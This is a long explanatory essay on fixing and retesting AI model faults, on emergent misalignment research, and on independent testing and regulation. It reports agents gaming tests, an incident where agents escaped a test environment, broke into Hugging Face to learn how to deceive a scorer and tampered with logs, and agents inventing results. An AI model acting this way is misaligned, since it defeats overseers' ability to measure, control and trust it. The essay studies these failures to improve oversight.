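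About 12,000 of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding them reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme mattered or any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well. This method also needs far more text than the advice did, since the misbehaviour rate was still falling at 350 million tokens.

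The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging because further training undoes many repairs. But that reinforcement learning used harmlessness tasks. Training that rewards a model for finishing a job by any means might well have a different effect, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in such training.

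Anthropic trained the models, wrote the scenarios and did the scoring. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model to get the new training, scored 0% on the blackmail scenarios and related ones, but says it can't rule out harmful behaviour that its tests don't detect. Other developers could train open models on the same kinds of data, which would be a better check than another test of Claude by Anthropic.

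### When narrow training does broad damage

Training Claude on good advice about users' dilemmas also improved how it behaved in its own dilemmas. Bad training data can have similarly broad effects. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow bad task starts to misbehave in unrelated areas.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the responses contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of innocent questions unrelated to code, for example praising Nazi ideas or saying that AIs should enslave people. The original model gave no harmful answers to these questions. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The effect seemed to disappear when the user in the training examples had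 asked for insecure code, say for a class, so the model was apparently learning something about the intent behind the code.

A developer who writes a few thousand examples to repair one fault therefore has to make sure they are sound. A small share of mistakes probably won't cause visible trouble. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) varied the share of bad examples and saw broad misbehaviour once a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was wrong. Natural text also seems less dangerous than invented conversations. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause this misbehaviour, while questions and answers based on the same stories did.

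In the first attempts at reversal, Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced broad misbehaviour to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the misbehaviour to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour decreased but did not quite return to their original level.

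Those were tests with ordinary questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, asked the same sort of question with a cue from the bad data, for example by telling the model to format its answer as a piece of Python code. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Training | Harmful answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
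| 90% insecure code, 10% good conversations | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% |

The last row compares a user who is bored on a road trip with one who is bored on a fishing trip.

Mixing in good data had mostly hidden the fault. Training on good data afterwards worked much better, and 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400. But that was ten times the rate on ordinary questions, and a service that writes code for millions of people would encounter the cue constantly. The researchers also retested the models trained on insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 still looked harmless on ordinary questions, but gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time when questions were framed as class material. The earlier test did not detect this because its questions lacked the cue.

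Another study casts doubt on how quickly reversal works. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one open model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to correct the model, and it then seemed to resist the second round of bad training. But the researchers noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and the model could be corrupted again. The experiment is small, but it is a good reason to check what else differs between the bad data and the data meant to correct it.

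Other repairs work on some models or datasets and not on others. One is steering, which changes a model's internal representations as it writes. Vetter and colleagues brought misbehaviour almost back to normal levels by steering one internal feature, but in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a larger model towards honesty lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 40.7% to 20.8% at best. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a kind of retraining that helped after risky financial advice and did nothing after bad medical advice. The paper's explanation is that this retraining works by restoring an ability that the bad data damaged, and the medical data had not damaged that ability.

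Preventing a fault during training may be easier than repairing it afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of internal directions during the training that causes broad misbehaviour cut that misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, whereas editing the weights afterwards left the tendency in place. A developer who still has the earlier checkpoint can also delete the examples that caused the problem and retrain, which worked on the artificial datasets that Kowal and colleagues used.

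Nobody can yet predict which repair will suit a given case. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), some researchers think that bad data strengthen a villainous character the model has already learned, others think that the model infers a bad intent, and others attribute the problem to the training process. Each group has used different models and data, so the explanations remain largely untested against one another.

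### What automated researchers learned from one test

The automated researchers of Chen and colleagues, which improved small models on ten faults, had three to five tests to work with for each fault. They could not see the test questions. Their score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result, *c*, that they closed on each of *m* tests:

$$(c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_m)^{1/m}$$

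Here, a method scores zero unless it improves results on every test. An ordinary average would let a large gain on one test make up for a loss on another.

In one experiment, the researchers gave a team a single test of prompt injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. The geometric score across the three tests is zero, although the ordinary average is about 20%, which looks like modest progress.

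The researchers repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams that each had a different test. Every team improved on its own test, but the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on tests not used to develop them. A method could also score well on a single test by refusing everything. On one test, methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those they accepted.

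With several tests, the gains held up much better. The winning methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced misbehaviour for nearly all the faults in an automated audit, where another model tries to provoke the fault over up to five turns. Beyond some point, though, a higher ranking may not bring a better audit result. For deception, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 in the audit and the winner scored 5.7, where lower is safer. The researchers checked only two faults in this way and treat the result as an open question.

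The agents beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which people had made proposals. This reflects the number of attempts more than skill, since the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually they resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but ten times they wrote training data that imitated a test. None of these attempts became a reported result.

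*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a more general worry, that automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leading a developer to believe wrongly that a repair has worked. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing faults that already had good tests. Their results are therefore good evidence that agents can cheaply repair faults somebody has learned to measure, but little evidence about other faults.

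### How to retest a repaired model

The developer should write the retest before designing the repair, or it will be tempted to test only what the repair does well. The retest should begin with the original failure. For the wrong dose, the developer would ask the model the parent's question several hundred times, since responses vary. By the rule of three, 300 answers without an error would put the error rate for that exact question below about 1%.

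The developer should next test variants of the question, with other weights, other medicines, doses in teaspoons and worried parents who leave out many of the details. If the model answers the original question correctly but fails on these, it has probably learned the answer to that question rather than how to handle dosing questions in general. Some variants should contain cues from the data that caused the fault. If the wrong doses came from a set of short, brisk answers, the developer should ask for an answer in that style. The developer should also test the question in the settings where people will use the model, such as with a pharmacy's system prompt or a search tool.

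People who had no part in the repair should write the held-out test, and it should differ from the original test in more than wording. If the original test was to calculate how much fluid to give a dehydrated child, for instance, the held-out test should require a similar calculation about something other than medicine. The developer should not use the held-out test to choose between repairs. If each useless repair has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. A developer that needs to compare many repairs should do so on one set of tests and use a separate set only for the repair it chooses.

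The developer also has to find out what the repair has damaged. General tests of knowledge and reasoning are a start, but damage is most likely in behaviour similar to what was repaired. For example, a model that has learned to be careful about children's doses may refuse to discuss adult ones. Improving one behaviour can also make another worse, as seems to have happened when GPT-6.1 Astra got better at working alone. The tests have to be large enough to detect a small change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 1% to 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 responses from each version. Training a third version for the same time on unrelated data also helps, because any change that appears there too doesn't come from the content of the repair.

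Checking a model's internal features may reveal a problem that behavioural tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that a feature linked to toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, a level at which their behavioural test showed no misbehaviour. They already knew which fault they were looking for, so such a signal is better used as a reason to test further than to stop.

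After release, the developer should count the same error in real conversations, using the same grader as before the repair, and compare the rates over similar weeks. It should sample conversations about doses separately, since they are such a tiny share that an overall rate would hide errors in them. It should repeat the whole retest whenever it trains the model further, adding some new variants each time, because failed cases used in the next round of training can no longer serve as tests.

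## Whether developers can be left to check their own tests and repairs

The developer usually writes the retest, runs it and decides whether the repaired model has passed. Anthropic did all three when it reduced blackmail by Claude, a product it sells. Some people think an outsider should do at least part of this work, while others doubt that anyone outside the company could do it as well as the developer.

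Developers know far more about their own models than outsiders do. They can read every training record, return to any checkpoint and ask the engineer who changed a reward. OpenAI traced the goblins by comparing reinforcement learning responses and their scores, which no outsider had. Apollo Research, an outside tester, accepts that outsiders could not feasibly build up as much expertise about a developer's training runs. Developers also have the chips to run large tests. One part of the automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra took about 200,000 chip-hours, which would cost $400,000 at the $2 an hour that the Olmo team assumed.

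Developers also have reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a training method, and a thief could use stolen weights. Outside testers need to keep their held-out questions secret too, because a developer that saw the questions might train on them, even by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the problem of "mutual privacy" and argue that outside testing can't work well until both sides have privacy.

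The main argument for outside testers is that they don't earn money when the model passes. They can also examine a developer's private records and publish only their conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more believable without revealing its secrets. Apollo Research adds that looking for deception takes different skills from building models, and that one group can develop those skills by working with several companies.

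But outside testers have an interest in pleasing developers, who usually give them access voluntarily. A tester who embarrasses a company may not get access to its next model. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that "you have to stay on their good side".

An independent test can also be a poor one. Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, criticises both Anthropic and METR for relying on claims that their assessments would have revealed a dangerous tendency. It argues that such claims aren't strongly supported by current tests of ability or by auditing games, in which testers search for a planted fault. If that is right, an independent test that uses the developer's methods could repeat the developer's mistake.

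### Time, cost and access

Outside testers work under severe practical limits. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days with a new model instead of weeks. Apollo Research had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. Several testers often share a single connection, which cuts them off once they reach a usage limit.

If a tester has three days, each task takes an hour, and the connection can run ten tasks at once, the tester can run 720 tasks. If none failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.4%, but even a rate near that limit would be too high if the failure were deleting a company's archive. Running all 720 tasks would also leave no time to correct a faulty grader and start again, as OpenAI did with Astra's health scores.

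Good tests are expensive to write as well as to run. EquiStamp, a company that tests models, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a hacking test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive said that information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before the tester ran any models.

Testers need a version of the model with the safeguards off to measure its dangerous abilities, and the finished product to test the safeguards. They may also need the model's chain of thought to tell a lie from a mistake, and its training records to find out why it lies. Testers who have only the public chatbot can find errors, but they can seldom explain them or check whether a repair removed the cause.

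### Harm during testing

Until 2026, most arguments about outside testing were about the last weeks before release. That summer, some models caused harm while their developers were still testing them.

In July 2026 OpenAI gave a hacking test to a large group of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, a day after the site disclosed the attack, to ask as a customer whether its own data were affected. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

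OpenAI concluded that the agents misbehaved most when they had a lot of time and computation to spend on a task that might be impossible. The hardest 22% of tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. The agents had less protection than a released product would have because they were in an internal test.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done, and their findings changed the explanation. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers. The outside researchers found that the agents could already produce the answer to any task without solving it properly, but expected the automatic scorer to fail them for that. They had attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it.

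The right repair depends on what the agents were aiming to do. If their aim was to get the answers, the developer could reduce the incentive by storing the answers somewhere safer. If their aim was to deceive the scorer, every test with an automatic scorer creates the same incentive, and the developer has to change what training rewards. This case is probably the best evidence so far that outside investigators can add something to a developer's own account, although OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion later.

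The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, though the events leading up to the attack had begun in May. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers had six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. OpenAI also did not publish the instructions it gave the agents involved in the attack. Other researchers would want to know whether better wording could have prevented it, because a clearer rule about the internet nearly eliminated attacks outside the exercise in the UK institute's tests of Astra.

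OpenAI's models had also accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during training and testing. The Korea Times reports that the one breach Australia's prime minister had made public took place in June, but that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a public mailbox. OpenAI later apologised. The delay could mean that OpenAI noticed the breach late, which calls for better monitoring, or that it reported the breach late, which calls for a firm deadline.

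Other developers have had similar trouble. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

The July attack also led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release while it strengthened its test environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company delayed its largest planned run for longer, until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

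### Moving the checks earlier

These incidents weaken the assumption that models do harm only after release, which underlies the view that developers should withhold a model until it passes its tests. A test just before release protects users, but it can't prevent damage the model does during training or the test itself. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had never released.

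Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final version could not have caught such incidents, because they arise much earlier. A model may also misbehave while the developer's own employees are using it, or try to corrupt the training of its successor. UK AISI, the British government's institute, suggests testing at several points in a model's life, such as when it first outperforms the best earlier model and when the developer connects it to new tools.

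In September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill people.

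A safety case, unlike a set of test scores, has to connect the evidence to a conclusion. For a training run, the conclusion might be that the model won't harm anyone outside the company. The developer could support it with three claims: that training gives the model little reason to misbehave, that the model can't get out of its test environment, and that somebody will stop it in time if it does. Each claim needs evidence, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest.

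The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the evidence OpenAI has in mind. People and agents would check the training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit, and graders would penalise a model that exploited one. Graders would not see the model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions. The developer would track how often the model recognises tests, and would block further progress if the rate passed set limits. It would also use versions of the model from earlier in the run to attack its own test environment, and store the agents' records where nobody can alter them.

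The last point answers something that happened in July, when the agents tampered with the logs of their own actions. It also shows what can go wrong in a safety case that counts several layers of protection. The chance that a model escapes unnoticed is

$$P(\text{escape}) \times P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{escape})$$

The chance that a model escapes undetected is the chance that it escapes multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses the escape. The second figure has to come from models that have escaped, because a model capable enough to get out may also be capable enough to falsify the records that the monitor reads. If a model escapes in one run in 100, the chance of an undetected escape is one in 10,000 if the monitor misses one escape in 100, but one in 200 if it misses half.

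OpenAI would have several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them could stop the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alarm in time, the run would pause automatically. The developer would also record where it had used a model's output, so that it could undo the effects if the model turned out to be misaligned (not behaving as its developer intended). These records would make it easier to prevent a faulty model's behavior from carrying over to the next model through training data.

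The proposal has obvious gaps. The reviewers all work for the company, and OpenAI says it is building towards full safety cases. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, although OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

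At the start of December, OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed common thresholds for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross one. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *T* tokens, it is

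$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model predicted the text as well as if it had given every correct token a probability of one in four. The figure depends on how the developer splits the text into tokens. If one developer splits a text into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,250, and their models predict the whole text equally well, a perplexity of 4 for the first becomes about 3 for the second. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare, and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' values over time, but they come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Someone outside the company would therefore have to measure perplexity for a threshold of this kind.

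### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the agreements, compares their terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
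| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These arrangements are a large improvement on giving testers three days with a finished model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company studying training, testing and internal use. Apollo can see some training data and unreleased checkpoints, and can publicly explain the limits on its work.

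Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access still falls well short of an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, read their raw chains of thought and study many records of earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

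The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most, because an internal model led the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in such a model, the board's safety committee would receive the finding, but the public would not.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that employees can tell assessors what to look for. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but it does not explain why Altman promised more in September.

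thezvi also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. An assessor could find the tests excellent without learning whether managers had ignored the results, as they largely did when expert testers felt uneasy about the flattering GPT-4o.

### Duties to correct or delete

The law gives some people a say in whether a developer corrects an error. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can demand that a company correct inaccurate personal data about them or, in some circumstances, erase their data. The company normally has a month to respond.

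The Austrian privacy group noyb has invoked this right in complaints about ChatGPT. In 2024 it complained that the chatbot kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block responses about the person, but that would also have blocked accurate information. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, in a response that also contained true details about his family. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false claim might remain in the model.

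Such complaints raise the question of whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store such data, so people can exercise their rights over its inputs and outputs, but not over the weights. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said that regulators must decide case by case, partly by assessing how likely it is that somebody could extract the data from the model.

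If the weights contain no personal data, the law may require only a reliable filter or a corrected source. If they do contain personal data, hiding a false statement may not be enough, and the developer would have to show that it had removed the data. That is hard to show because further training can bring back data that seemed to be gone. The GDPR doesn't prescribe unlearning, retraining or any other technique. It also protects only data about people, so the parent who got a wrong drug dose could not use it to make the developer correct the dose.

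American regulators have sometimes ordered a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company it accused of misleading users about face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The FTC made similar demands of the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper consent, and of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops. European regulators may have a similar power, since the European Data Protection Board has said they could order a developer to erase a model it had trained unlawfully.

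An order of this kind does not require anyone to trace an error to the training example that caused it. But it penalises a company for how it got its data, whether or not the model makes mistakes, so a model that gives wrong doses after training on lawfully obtained web pages would be unaffected. The company also does not have to build a better model afterwards. Deleting a large general model could waste the whole cost of training it, so regulators may hesitate to order deletion.

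### Duties to test

The EU's AI Act imposes the clearest duties to test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, although a developer can contest this. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail. Developers must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

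The Act does not itself require anyone other than the developer to do the routine testing. A voluntary code of practice adds outside evaluators, with exceptions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets this law and California's, covers its released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from models evading human oversight. The rules are therefore weakest for internal use, where some of the harm in 2026 occurred.

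California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report certain serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. It does not require an independent audit. Reporting an incident to California doesn't guarantee that a victim in another country hears about it, so a law like this might not have given Australia an earlier warning.

Elsewhere, outside testing depends largely on developers agreeing to it. Institutes run by the British and American governments test models that companies choose to give them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes outside assessment of their safety controls, but no company faces a legal penalty for breaking it. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its agreements with four assessors help it meet its commitments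 under the accord.

This may change. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026). A company has some reason to want such requirements, since being cautious is less likely to put it behind its competitors if they must follow the same rules. Courts may act sooner. Mother Jones reports that Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. In November, California also sued the company, citing 80 incidents in which it had allegedly lost control of its models.

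### Repeating the tests and the repairs

Outsiders could settle much of this dispute by repeating developers' work. They could first rerun a published test on the same model with the same grader, which would reveal simple mistakes and selective reporting. They could then write new prompts that test for the same fault. If the published result held on the original prompts but not on the new ones, the developer had probably been honest but had tested too narrowly.

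The developer and the outside testers should agree beforehand on how large a difference between their results would warrant investigation. Suppose the developer reports errors in 1% of 2,000 responses and the outsiders find them in 1.5% of another 2,000. Chance could easily explain that difference. If the rates were the same but each side had tested 10,000 responses, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and somebody should investigate.

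To check a claimed repair, outside testers would need the model from both before and after the repair, so that they could run the whole retest themselves with prompts the developer had never seen. They would also check whether a little harmless further training brought the fault back. If they picked 30 repairs at random from all those the developer claimed, and all 30 passed, then probably fewer than about 10% of the developer's repairs would fail these tests. The testers would need to pick at random because the developer could otherwise offer only its best work.

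Serious incidents call for deeper access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR wants: running the models involved, interviewing staff, and searching the training records for earlier cases in which similar behaviour earned a reward. Investigators could then remove the suspected data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappeared. They would also check whether the developer's planned repair dealt with the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a short factual report would have to come first.

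None of this shows whether the developer's greater knowledge outweighs its interest in a good result. To measure that, a third group could plant faults in several models and give each model to a team from the developer and a team from outside. Both teams would have the same time, computing power and records, and neither would know which models were faulty. If the developer's team found many more faults, outsiders should mainly audit its work. If the outsiders did as well, the developer's objection that they lack the expertise would be much weaker. In a second round, the outsiders should get only the access they have today, to measure how many more faults they miss under the present restrictions.
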